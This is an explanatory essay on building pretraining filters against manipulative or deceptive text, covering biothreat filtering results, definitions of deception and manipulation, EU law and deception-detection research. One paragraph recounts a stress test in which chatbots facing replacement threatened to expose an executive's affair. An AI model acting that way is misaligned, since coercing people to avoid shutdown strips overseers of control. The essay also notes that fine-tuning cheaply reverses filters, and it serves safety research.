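# Defining and classifying manipulative or deceptive text for pretraining corpus filters

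## How a pretraining filter works, and the proposal to aim one at manipulation

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. It gains most of its abilities from a very large body of writing, the pretraining corpus, before its developers tune it to answer questions, follow instructions or refuse requests. The corpus consists mostly of web pages. A modern one usually holds trillions of tokens, the units of text a model reads, each about three quarters of an English word. That is too much for people to read, so software selects the text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes the usual process, in which raw pages go through text extraction, language identification, deduplication and a quality check before they join the corpus.

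A pretraining filter is a rule or classifier that keeps certain documents, or parts of them, out of a model's training data. Developers have long filtered out junk pages and toxic language, and more recently material that could help someone build a weapon. Some people now want to filter out manipulative and deceptive text too, hoping to make the model less able or less likely to manipulate people. Deception here means trying to make someone believe something the author does not believe, even if it is true. Manipulation means influencing someone through trickery or pressure instead of by giving reasons, though writers disagree about where it begins.

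### Building a filter

Building a filter starts with a written definition of the text to remove, called the target text. Someone then labels each document in a sample as target or harmless. Doing this by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often give much of the labelling to a large language model with the definition in its prompt.

That large model costs too much to run over the whole corpus, so the developers use its labels to train a much smaller model, the classifier. The classifier scores every document in the corpus, and the filter flags and removes those that score above a threshold the developers choose. The developers then pretrain the language model on the remaining documents.

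Some filters use a list of forbidden words or blocked websites instead of a classifier. *Position* (2026), which warns that censors could use alignment techniques, notes that these simple rules can easily remove specific facts or historical events, but that removing an abstract concept or a viewpoint takes a trained model. Manipulation is a very abstract concept, so a filter for it would probably need a trained model.

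Four terms describe how well a filter does its job:

- Prevalence is the share of the corpus that is target text to begin with.
- Recall is the share of the target text that the filter catches.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless text that the filter wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged text that really is target text.

False positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. A filter can have a very low false positive rate and still have poor precision, because when the target is rare, even a small fraction of the harmless text can exceed all the target text the filter catches. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but also removes more harmless text.

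### The filters for weapons knowledge

The best evidence that pretraining filters work comes from biology and chemistry. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a model that lacked "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts about viruses and laboratory technique that are fairly harmless on their own but closely related to what a maker of biological weapons would need. Labelling was easier because a public benchmark, WMDP-Bio, came with 24,453 scientific papers on the sensitive topics and another 66,360 on general biology.

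The filter's first stage was a blocklist. The language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary writing from 15,231 of the sensitive papers. After a second check and the removal of terms too common in general biology, 6,178 remained. Any document with two or more of these terms went on for review. The rest, nearly 92% of a main corpus of about 410 million documents, passed after a simple text search. In testing, the blocklist had a recall of about 98%. Its precision was only 44% on a test set that included web pages, so more than half of what it flagged there was harmless.

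The second stage was meant to fix that. O'Brien and colleagues trained ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier, on 198,184 labelled documents and used it to score only the documents the blocklist had flagged. Almost all the expert-labelled documents were scientific papers, which represent the web poorly, so the team also had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added about 75,000 web documents labelled by Llama. The classifier removed about 5% of the documents in the final, higher-quality portion of the training data at a threshold of 0.0105, and about 2% at 0.5. Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

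The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, with and without filtering. The strictest version used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of the main corpus. On benchmark questions that the model had to complete without seeing the options, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, which is about chance. On multiple-choice questions, it fell from 43% to 35%, where guessing gives 25%. The average score on general tests fell by half a percentage point, but it rose slightly in a version that used the classifier for the final portion of training.

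The filtering drew attention because its effect lasted so well. Developers can also suppress knowledge after pretraining, but anyone with a copy of the model can usually restore it with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of text). The filtered models showed substantial resistance to fine-tuning on biothreat-related text through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool easily bypasses the filter.

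Anthropic ran a similar filtering experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of scoring documents, ranging from counting terms such as the names of dangerous substances to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harm. Sonnet did best on their test documents, with an F1 score (a single number that combines precision and recall) of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run over the corpus. They instead used a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

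Adding Sonnet as a second reviewer unexpectedly made the filter worse, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that their test documents, which language models had written, did not look enough like real web pages. They also wonder whether the definition of harm has nuances that labelled examples convey and a prompt does not. Either problem could also affect a filter that finds manipulation by prompting a large model.

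The main result was a 33% relative reduction in harmful capability. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25% on this test, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on prose, code, mathematics or ordinary science. The filter was a success, but the 33% figure makes it look like a larger one than it was, because the model's advantage over guessing was small to start with.

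The durability of such filters is more in doubt now than it was in 2025. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. They found that the filter did selective damage, but that about 80 dollars of computing undid it. They estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than 100 dollars if the attacker already has suitable data. That condition is important in biology, where O'Brien and colleagues had argued that data would be the bottleneck because the benchmark and its papers cost over 200,000 dollars to put together. Data is hardly a bottleneck for manipulation, since ordinary spam folders already contain examples.

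### Why biology is easy to find

A random sample of the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist includes "phlebovirus", "hemadsorption", "canarypox virus" and "siderophore metabolism". These terms rarely appear outside writing about biology. A text search can therefore clear nine in ten documents with very little computation, and the classifier only has to separate the sensitive parts of biology from the rest. That is still difficult, as the 44% precision shows, but it is a much smaller problem than searching the whole web.

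Manipulation has no such vocabulary. A phishing email from a thief posing as a bank asks the reader to confirm account details before Friday, and a real bank might send nearly the same words. Dartmouth's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?* (2024) reports that in one collection of conversations labelled for manipulation, the manipulative and non-manipulative sentences were semantically indistinguishable. Without a word list for the first sorting, a classifier would have to score every document in the corpus.

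The computation required is probably not the main obstacle to filtering pretraining data for manipulation. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of how deceptive behaviour arises in AI systems, says that filtering out deceptive examples is often "prohibitively costly at scale", but that seems too pessimistic. If ModernBERT had scored every document for *Deep Ignorance* instead of only the flagged ones, and the rest were of similar length, filtering would have used perhaps 3 or 4% of training computation instead of under 1%. A developer that wanted the result could accept that. It is harder to know whether the scores would measure manipulation.

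There is another reason not to expect the success in biology to carry over. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filters for toxic or generally harmful text had not produced durable safeguards. They hypothesize that scientific knowledge is easier to filter out because it is precise and a model gets it from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap. A propensity, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge, so they suggest that a model may still be able to show it even after a filter removes examples of it.

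Manipulation falls on both sides of their distinction. A model that never saw guides to isolating and controlling a partner might lack some of the techniques they teach. But flattering someone or inventing a deadline takes no more expertise than a model can pick up from ordinary conversation.

### From topics to conduct

The idea of protecting people by keeping machines ignorant of them predates the current filters. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), a post by the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant, argued for more work on advanced systems that contain no model of human psychology. One reason was that a system that can predict our mistakes is already close to being able to exploit them: "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Another was that a system's work is harder to check if it models people. Suppose a system designs a city's transit network and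 people check the plan. If the system knows nothing about people, a plan that looks good is decent evidence of a good plan, but if it knows what people find convincing, the plan may look good because it suits the inspectors.

The two authors admitted that such a system would be hard to use, because most tasks we would give a machine depend on our preferences. Filtering is a related but easier approach, since it keeps the language model and removes only some of its training text. Chen and colleagues suggest a version of it in their closing pages: remove AI research papers that describe effective strategies for scheming, deception or sabotage by AI systems, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. They say the resulting models might be both less capable of it and less inclined towards it, but they did not test this. Their proposal covers only misbehaviour by AI, though papers on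 that topic do at least have a recognisable subject.

*Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* (Clarke, 2024) targets deceptive content wherever it occurs. Antonio Clarke wrote the post as a final project for an AI alignment course run by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. Under the proposal, an existing language model scores each piece of the corpus from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be deceptive. The developer deletes text that scores above an upper threshold. A language model rewrites text that scores between the upper and lower thresholds to make it honest while keeping its overall meaning. Text below the lower threshold is left unchanged.

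Clarke's main reason for the proposal is that tuning after pretraining leaves harmful abilities latent in the model, and a cleverly worded prompt can bring them out. A model that never learned to deceive would have no such ability to bring out. Clarke adds that existing filters screen for poor quality or toxicity and cannot pick out conduct such as deception or power-seeking. Clarke also argues that rewriting text loses less information than deleting it.

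Clarke accepts that the model may lose some general ability, and that a model trained without deceptive language may be bad at recognising deception in others. Clarke also acknowledges that a developer could not retrain from scratch every time it wanted to change a value. Clarke estimates that the method would add about $187,500, or 4.3%, to the cost of training a model like GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model). The largest concession is that nobody had tried the proposal. Clarke checked that the software could score and rewrite text, but did not train a model on the output.

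The lack of definitions for the target behaviours seems at least as serious a gap, though Clarke treats it more lightly. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* lists "clear definitions and examples" of deception and the other behaviours as future research. The weapons filters started with a definition, or at least with a large set of expert-labelled papers that served as one. Here the scoring model has to supply its own notion of what counts as deceptive, so the two thresholds apply to scores whose meaning nobody has defined.

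Martin Skladany (2025), a law professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, calls instead for lawmakers to ban behavioural economics and neuroscience research from training data. His essay in the magazine *Noema*, *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, lists framing effects, loss aversion, herd behaviour, choice overload, present bias, the endowment effect and anchoring, as well as research on how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions. He calls such bans "datarails", by analogy with the guardrails that limit what a model may say.

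Skladany opens with an Anthropic stress test in which chatbots that learned an executive planned to replace them often threatened to expose his affair. He asks what would stop later systems from using the whole research literature on human weakness against their users. He doubts that controls on output can succeed, because people keep finding prompts that get past them and because slow manipulation, spread thinly through mostly accurate text, is hard to flag. He thinks checking the data before training is much simpler. He cites China as proof that this can work, because its censors have removed discussion of Tiananmen Square from the internet its citizens see.

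The comparison makes the proposal look a little better than it is, because Tiananmen Square is a historical event with a name and a date, the kind of target that *Position* counts as easy. But Skladany's targets also have names, and "loss aversion" and "endowment effect" would work tolerably well on a blocklist. In this respect, his plan is much more practical than Clarke's.

The problem is that the filter would remove a textbook chapter on anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it, but keep a phishing email. Clarke's filter, if it worked, would do roughly the reverse. Both authors want a less manipulative model, but they disagree almost completely about which documents produce one.

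Skladany concedes that some people, companies and governments would ignore a ban and that an international treaty would take time, but he thinks required documentation, random samples of training data and bounties for hackers would help with domestic enforcement. He would allow exceptions for medical and public health research, and for specialised educational tools behind a firewall. He also concedes that a model might work out human weaknesses on its own from how people communicate with each other, but argues that this is no excuse for doing nothing now.

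That last concession may be the most damaging, because the rest of the corpus consists of people's communication with each other. Kumar and Garrabrant thought even abstract puzzles reveal some information about the people who set them. Their example of a system unlikely to model humans was one trained in a computer-generated world, without any human text.

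## Choosing a definition that can be applied to a document

Neither Clarke nor Skladany starts from a definition of manipulation. Philosophers have offered many since the late 1970s, and they have argued about lying since Augustine. Their work is much more careful than the filter proposals, but it mostly concerns what one person does to another, in examples where the philosopher specifies what the speaker believes and wants. Someone labelling text for a filter usually has only the page. A definition is useful here only if it picks out the text the developer wants to remove and a labeller can apply it by reading.

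Eight passages make the definitions easier to compare:

1. A phishing email, in which a thief posing as a bank warns that the reader's account will close on Friday unless she confirms her password.
2. A thriller in which a character receives the same email, word for word.
3. A shop's product page that says "only 3 left".
4. A campaign speech that plays on fear of what will happen if the other side wins.
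5. A message in which a house seller bluffs a buyer about a rival offer.
6. A history book that reprints a propaganda leaflet.
7. A textbook chapter on anchoring.
8. A guide to isolating and controlling a partner.

Most people would probably want to filter out the phishing email and the guide, and keep the thriller, the history book and the textbook. People who agree about the rest of the list could easily disagree about the shop page, the speech and the bluff.

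### Deception

Definitions of deceptive text usually start from lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a traditional definition with four conditions: a liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. A web page can easily meet the addressee condition, since Mahon allows that people can lie to a general audience in a magazine advertisement or an email to a mailing list.

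A statement does not have to be false to be a lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta where his comrade is hiding. Ibbieta thinks the man is with his cousins but tells the guards that the man is in the cemetery, which turns out to be true. Ibbieta still lied. Conversely, a politician who sincerely but wrongly announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied.

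Deception covers more than lying. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement meant to mislead. People can also deceive with a question, or by wearing a wedding ring when they are not married. Some philosophers also count leaving something out as deception, but a labeller is unlikely to notice this because the missing fact is not in the document.

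Strictly speaking, deception requires that someone come to hold a false belief. A phishing email that no one believes has deceived no one, so a page can show at most an attempt, and a filter can simply count attempts. The writer's beliefs and intentions are much harder to determine. Mahon discusses a man called Andrew who writes a book purporting to prove that there are vampires in England, so that his friend Ben will believe it. If Ben does, Andrew has deceived him. But someone who sincerely believed in vampires could write exactly the same book, and no reader could tell from the text which of them wrote it.

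Some philosophers set weaker conditions for deception. Thomas Carson would say that a person deceives someone by assuring them that a bridge is safe, while having no belief about it either way, if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan go further and allow unintentional deception. But if intention isn't required, a person who mistakenly gives a friend the wrong date for a talk has deceived the friend. The definition then becomes little more than a test of truth, though a labeller could at least look up the facts.

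Dropping intention would also remove the part of the definition that deals with fiction. On the traditional view, a sentence in a novel is still a statement, but the novelist is not lying because she does not intend readers to believe it. A novelist who wanted readers to take the book for a true story in disguise would be lying. Intention distinguishes a phishing email in a thriller from a real one with the same wording and the same false claims.

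Philosophers disagree about whether bluffing is lying. Under the traditional definition, the house seller is a liar. Carson thinks a statement is a lie only in a setting where the speaker guarantees its truth, and that two hardened negotiators who expect each other to misstate their limits give no such guarantee. Roy Sorensen calls a negotiator's falsehood a bald-faced lie. The house seller's bluff is harder to excuse than that of Carson's negotiators, because a family buying its first home may well believe the rival offer is real. A labeller applying Carson's view would have to know how experienced the buyer was.

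### Manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good reasons to give her. Noggle lists ten tactics Irving might try, including charming her, exaggerating the advantages of his option, nagging her, making her feel guilty, making her doubt her own judgment, and threatening to sulk. He grants that not everyone will count all ten as manipulation, and that the details can matter. If Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may be fair. A labeller who reads "think what this will do to your mother" usually doesn't know what the plan was, and so can't judge whether the appeal to guilt is fair.

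One way to define manipulation is as influence that bypasses reason. If we take "bypass" literally, the definition fits subliminal advertising as films portray it, but none of Irving's tactics, since Tonya can still think about what he says. If we loosen it to cover any influence other than rational argument, it also includes graphic warnings about smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule and dressing up for a job interview. If we count some appeals to emotion as a kind of reason, we need another way to identify the manipulative ones, which was the purpose of the definition.

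In Massimo Renzo's more careful version, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone else's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. Noggle finds this appealing but points out that there are many notions of a reason, including moral and prudential ones, so the view is hard to assess until someone specifies which notion applies.

Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. On this view, a manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or misplaced attention. This fits Iago well, since he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions. It also fits the campaign speech, because fear is unsuitable when the danger is small.

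Philosophers disagree about whether the manipulator's own view or the facts should decide if the danger is small. Claudia Mills and, in his earlier work, Noggle go by what the manipulator regards as a bad reason or a faulty state of mind, while Jason Hanna goes by what is actually faulty. A labeller using Hanna's standard can research how large the danger is, but one using the other standard has to find out what the candidate privately thinks of it, which more or less requires a confession. The trickery account also leaves out some obvious cases, since nagging and emotional blackmail can work without any trick.

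Pressure accounts were made for those cases. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. Most writers who defend pressure accounts claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Pressure often shows in the wording, as a deadline or a threat of disapproval, so a labeller can identify it more reliably than trickery. But harmless text can contain the same features, such as a library's reminder that a book is due on Friday and that there is a fine for returning it late.

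The obvious option is to join the accounts with an "or", as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Philosophers complain that such a definition does not explain what the two halves have in common. Noggle answered in 2025 that both work by inducing a mistake, since trickery gives people a faulty state of mind and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgment. It is not yet clear that pressure always works this way. This hardly matters for a filter, because a labeller can apply the definition without knowing what unites its halves.

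A few philosophers doubt that any definition will work. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no single feature we associate with manipulation is necessary or sufficient for it. Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities and lacking transparency. On this view, cases range from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation with no sharp boundary. This is less of a problem for a classifier, which produces a score anyway. But someone still has to label the training data, and Cohen gives labellers no rule for weighing one feature against another.

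Anne Barnhill suggests that for many purposes we can identify the feature that prompts a complaint of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one would be enough for a legal right against manipulation. This is probably the most useful advice in the literature for someone building a filter, because it suggests listing objectionable techniques without waiting for a theory of what they share.

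### Hidden influence and the four axes

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, a definition that has been especially influential. Their paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them. The focus on personal targeting makes this definition hard to apply to a corpus. If a shop shows "only 3 left" just to customers whom its software has marked as impulsive, the saved page looks the same as one shown to every customer.

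The main objection to defining manipulation as covert is that people often manipulate each other openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, raise the same problem about guilt trips. They still consider covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warn that relying on it will sometimes fail.

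*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defends the link between manipulation and covertness. It argues that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not, so either way they have not been manipulated. These two categories do not seem to cover every case. A parent who gives in to a child's nagging knows about the influence but has not meaningfully assented to it. The parent has not been coerced either, because coercion, on the definition the paper quotes, means leaving someone only one acceptable option, and the parent could have kept saying no.

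It is also unclear what would be hidden in a piece of writing. A shopper can see the words "only 3 left" but may not know the shop's purpose, or may not notice that scarcity makes things look more attractive. A labeller can only guess what the shopper knows or notices. The stated reason for caring about hidden influence is that it damages autonomy, but this does not help the labeller either. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests could show that manipulative technology causes a loss of autonomy.

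Carroll and colleagues separate four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary (incentives, intent, covertness and harm), but they do not settle on a definition. They look at how someone could measure each axis in an AI system, and their methods rely on information that a labeller with only a document lacks.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. An analyst can diagram the system's decisions, their effects and the reward, then look for a path from decision to reward that runs through a person's beliefs or behaviour. For a human author, the nearest equivalent to the reward is something like a commission or a vote. The shop's interest is obvious on a product page, but a glowing review may not mention that the manufacturer paid for it. Even a known incentive is weak evidence of manipulation, since honest shopkeepers also profit from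 sales.

Carroll and colleagues use a behavioural standard for intent, which a system meets if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its actions will serve some objective. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence. For covertness, researchers could ask people whether they knew what the system was doing, although people are often wrong about this and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. To assess harm, researchers would have to estimate how someone would have fared otherwise, compare that with how she actually fared, and make a value judgment about which outcome was worse.

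All of this requires access to the author or the audience. A tester can run a chatbot repeatedly under different conditions, but can't do the same with the author of a 2009 forum post. Carroll and colleagues mention pretraining data only briefly. They say it contains examples of manipulation, in novels for instance, and that these can be difficult to filter out because manipulation can be subtle.

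Some researchers have proposed avoiding the value judgment by classing all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. Carroll and colleagues object that this would classify software as manipulative if it orders maths exercises to help students learn more. The definition would not work as a rule for documents, because almost everyone who writes for an audience hopes to influence it.

### The legal definition

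Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

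Franklin and colleagues complained that the draft AI Act left its key terms undefined, and they proposed a definition of manipulative techniques based on incentives, intent and covertness. The final Act does not define the techniques either, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, do. Under the guidelines, manipulative techniques are designed to influence behaviour, or objectively aim to influence it, in a way that undermines autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people.

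This wording avoids several of the philosophers' difficulties. It does not require intent, because an effect is enough. It can cover open techniques, because *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes those that people notice but cannot resist. It can also cover palters, because the guidelines cite a ruling by the EU's top court that accurate information may mislead if presented in a distorting way.

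The guidelines also borrow a test for establishing an effect from consumer law. A regulator does not have to prove that a practice changed anyone's mind, only that it was likely to affect an average consumer's decision. A labeller could likewise estimate how a page would affect an average reader instead of looking for real readers. The estimate would still be a guess, and the test could miss phishing emails, because the average reader probably deletes them.

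In other respects the legal definition is a poor model for a filter. The Commission wants the prohibition read narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The prohibition therefore leaves out lawful persuasion, and under the recital, common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. It would rarely cover even a false "only 3 left", which rarely causes significant harm. Regulators are also supposed to investigate the facts of each case, which nobody can do for hundreds of millions of documents. The wording had also had little testing a year after the prohibitions took effect, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement.

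In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts the filter's premise that a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many instances of them, and it cites Carroll and colleagues. But the Act regulates what the system does and offers no way to recognise those instances in the data.

### Five rules for a labeller

The accounts above, together with Skladany's proposal, reduce to five rules that a developer could write at the top of a labelling guide:

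- **Falsity:** remove text that states something false.
- **Intent:** remove text whose author means to mislead the reader.
- **Technique:** remove text that uses a technique from a written list, such as a threatening deadline, scarcity, an appeal to fear or a guilt trip.
- **Effect:** remove text that harms readers or moves them to do what they otherwise would not.
- **Topic:** remove text about manipulation.

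The table gives the verdict a labeller would reach from the page alone. Where the verdict depends on a fact that isn't on the page, the table lists that fact. For the technique rule, we assume the labeller considers only the words on the page, not who is using them on whom.

| Passage | Falsity | Intent | Technique | Effect | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | Depends on who sent it | Depends on who sent it | Remove | Depends on the readers | Keep |
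| Same email in a thriller | Remove | Keep | Remove | Depends on the readers | Keep |
| "Only 3 left" | Depends on the stock | Depends on what the shop knew | Remove | Depends on the readers | Keep |
| Campaign speech | Depends on the facts | Depends on what the speaker believed | Remove | Depends on the readers | Keep |
| House seller's bluff | Depends on whether a rival exists | Depends on whether a rival exists | Remove | Depends on the readers | Keep |
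| Propaganda leaflet in a history book | Depends on the leaflet's claims | Keep | Remove | Depends on the readers | Remove |
| Textbook chapter on anchoring | Keep | Keep | Keep | Depends on the readers | Remove |
| Guide to controlling a partner | Keep | Keep | Remove | Depends on the readers | Remove |

Applying the falsity rule would take stock records and a fact-checker, even though the rule looks objective. The only passage it would clearly exclude is the thriller, because the bank and the account do not exist, and excluding it would be a mistake. The rule would also remove honest errors and out-of-date timetables, but it would miss text that misleads with true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about real recent crashes to stop you boarding a plane.

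The intent rule is closest to what people mean by deception, and it rightly excludes the thriller and the history book. But labellers can't use it to classify the phishing email, the shop page, the speech or the bluff without knowing the author's state of mind, which they would have to infer from the wording. Psychologists have run experiments for decades on how well people can do this.

The rule also fails to remove the guide to controlling a partner. The guide's author may be entirely frank with the reader, but the guide harms the partner, who may never see the page. The philosophical definitions all describe what a speaker does to an audience, so they do not cover instructions for manipulating someone else. A developer who wants to remove the guide has to add a separate clause for it.

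The technique rule is much easier to apply. It catches the phishing email, and it catches the guide if the guide includes lines for the reader to use on the partner. It also removes the thriller, the speech and the history book. It removes the shop page whether or not the number is right, although "only 3 left" helps customers when it is true.

Noggle's ten tactics would be a reasonable first draft of the list, but they include charming people and exaggerating the advantages of an option, which would cover a large share of product pages and job applications. A shorter list would flag fewer ordinary documents but miss more manipulation.

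The effect rule gives the same answer in every row because a document doesn't show how it affected its readers. If labellers instead imagined an average reader, as in consumer law, they would probably remove the speech, since candidates give speeches to move people. They might well remove the thriller too. Carroll and colleagues note this weakness in a definition by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their definition might class a harmless story that plays on emotions as harmful.

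Restricting the rule to harmful text would make it narrower, but it would miss the guide unless it also covered harm to people other than the reader, as Article 5 does. Manipulation also doesn't always harm its target. In Noggle's example, Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop Tonya from going back to an abusive partner. Many people would forgive him but still call the tactic manipulative.

The topic rule is the easiest of the five to apply, and it correctly removes the guide. But it also removes the textbook and the history book. It keeps the phishing email, the shop page, the speech and the bluff, the four passages in which somebody is trying to influence the reader. That is a poor result for anyone who thinks models learn to manipulate by imitating examples.

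The technique and topic rules are practical for a labeller but too broad. The intent rule describes the target better, but a labeller cannot check it. A developer could get some of the benefit of the intent rule by narrowing the technique rule to remove only text that uses a listed technique on its own reader or teaches the reader to use one on someone else.

A labeller can apply this version without knowing what the author believed or intended. It keeps the thriller and the history book if the labeller sees enough of the surrounding page to know that the email is part of a story and the leaflet is a quotation. It removes the guide, and it probably keeps the anchoring chapter unless the chapter includes advice on opening bids. But it still removes the honest shop page along with the dishonest one, and rewording the definition would not help, because the two pages are identical and the shops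 differ only in what they have in stock.

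## Whether deception can be read from the text alone

A labeller could apply the intent rule from the text alone if lying changed the way people write. Psychologists and computer scientists have looked for such changes for decades, and many have reported finding them. If they are right, a classifier could learn to detect these changes, and a filter could use it to remove deceptive text without anyone checking the facts.

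### Why a lie might leave traces

The basic hypothesis is that people describe events they experienced differently from events they made up. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) trace the usual cues to deception to several psychological theories.

One theory is that lying takes mental effort. A liar has to invent a story and keep it consistent, so lies should have shorter, simpler sentences and fewer words that draw distinctions, such as "but" and "except". Another is that liars protect themselves by keeping their distance from what they are saying, so they should use "I" and "my" less and "he" or "they" more. The standard list of cues to deception also includes more words for negative emotions such as anger and sadness.

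Two other theories predict that lies contain less detail. According to "reality monitoring", memories of real events are full of sights, sounds, places and times that invented accounts lack. According to the "verifiability approach", liars avoid names, places and times because someone could check them.

These theories apply better to statements by witnesses and suspects than to web pages. Reality monitoring might help detect a hotel review written by someone who never stayed there. It is almost no help in detecting a false "only 3 left" notice on a shop page, because a true notice wouldn't describe a memory either.

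The cues also vary with the writer. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars used "I" less in individualistic cultures but more in collectivistic ones. People writing in a second language tend to give simpler, less detailed accounts even when they are honest, and these traits are also treated as signs of deception.

### How well people and classifiers do

The usual source for the human baseline is a 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* as showing that the average person detects deception barely above chance. People tend to assume that others are telling the truth, and most cues to deception are weak.

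*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people who judged whether a statement was deceptive were right 50 to 52% of the time. People who relied only on how detailed the statement was were right 65 to 70% of the time. When Kleinberg and colleagues tested the same method on a different set of stories, it still helped, but the effect was only about a third as large as in one of the original experiments.

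A developer can't get a good training set by paying people to mark deceptive pages, because they would mostly mark the pages they find suspicious.

Classifiers do better, with an estimated average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies, according to pooled results from 3,653 models in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026). This is the best evidence that text carries some information about lying. Newer methods have added little. After adjustment for other differences between the experiments, large language models scored about one percentage point lower than simple statistical models. Older methods, which rely on hand-scoring by trained people, reach 70 or 71%, and Loconte and colleagues suspect that all these methods have a ceiling of 70 to 75%.

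Even that figure may be too high, because many of the labels behind it are doubtful. Only 36 of the 289 reports in the review used lies that the researchers could fully check, such as false descriptions of an object or a video. In about a quarter of the reports, the researchers inferred which statements were lies, sometimes from the opinions of human judges.

The classifiers also perform poorly when one class is rare. Loconte and colleagues estimate an average accuracy of 83.6% when 90% of the statements belong to one class, which is below the 90% that a program would score by always choosing the more common class.

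### The DeFaBel experiments

Velutharambath and colleagues suspected that much of the reported success in detecting deception from text came from how researchers had collected their data. To test this, they built three collections of text, called DeFaBel. They labelled a text deceptive if its author argued for a claim without believing it, whether or not the claim was true.

The first collection used 30 claims on which people's beliefs vary, such as the claim that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. In Germany, 171 paid participants wrote short, persuasive arguments for these claims and then said what they really believed. They wrote 1,031 texts, of which 62% were deceptive.

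This design could mislabel texts, because arguing for a claim can change the writer's mind before they report their belief. For the second and third collections, participants saw five pairs of opposing claims and picked the claim they believed most strongly. They confirmed the choice and gave their reasons before writing anything else. Each participant then wrote one argument for the claim and one for its opposite. To raise the stakes slightly, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum. They collected 968 texts in German and 804 in English, half of them deceptive.

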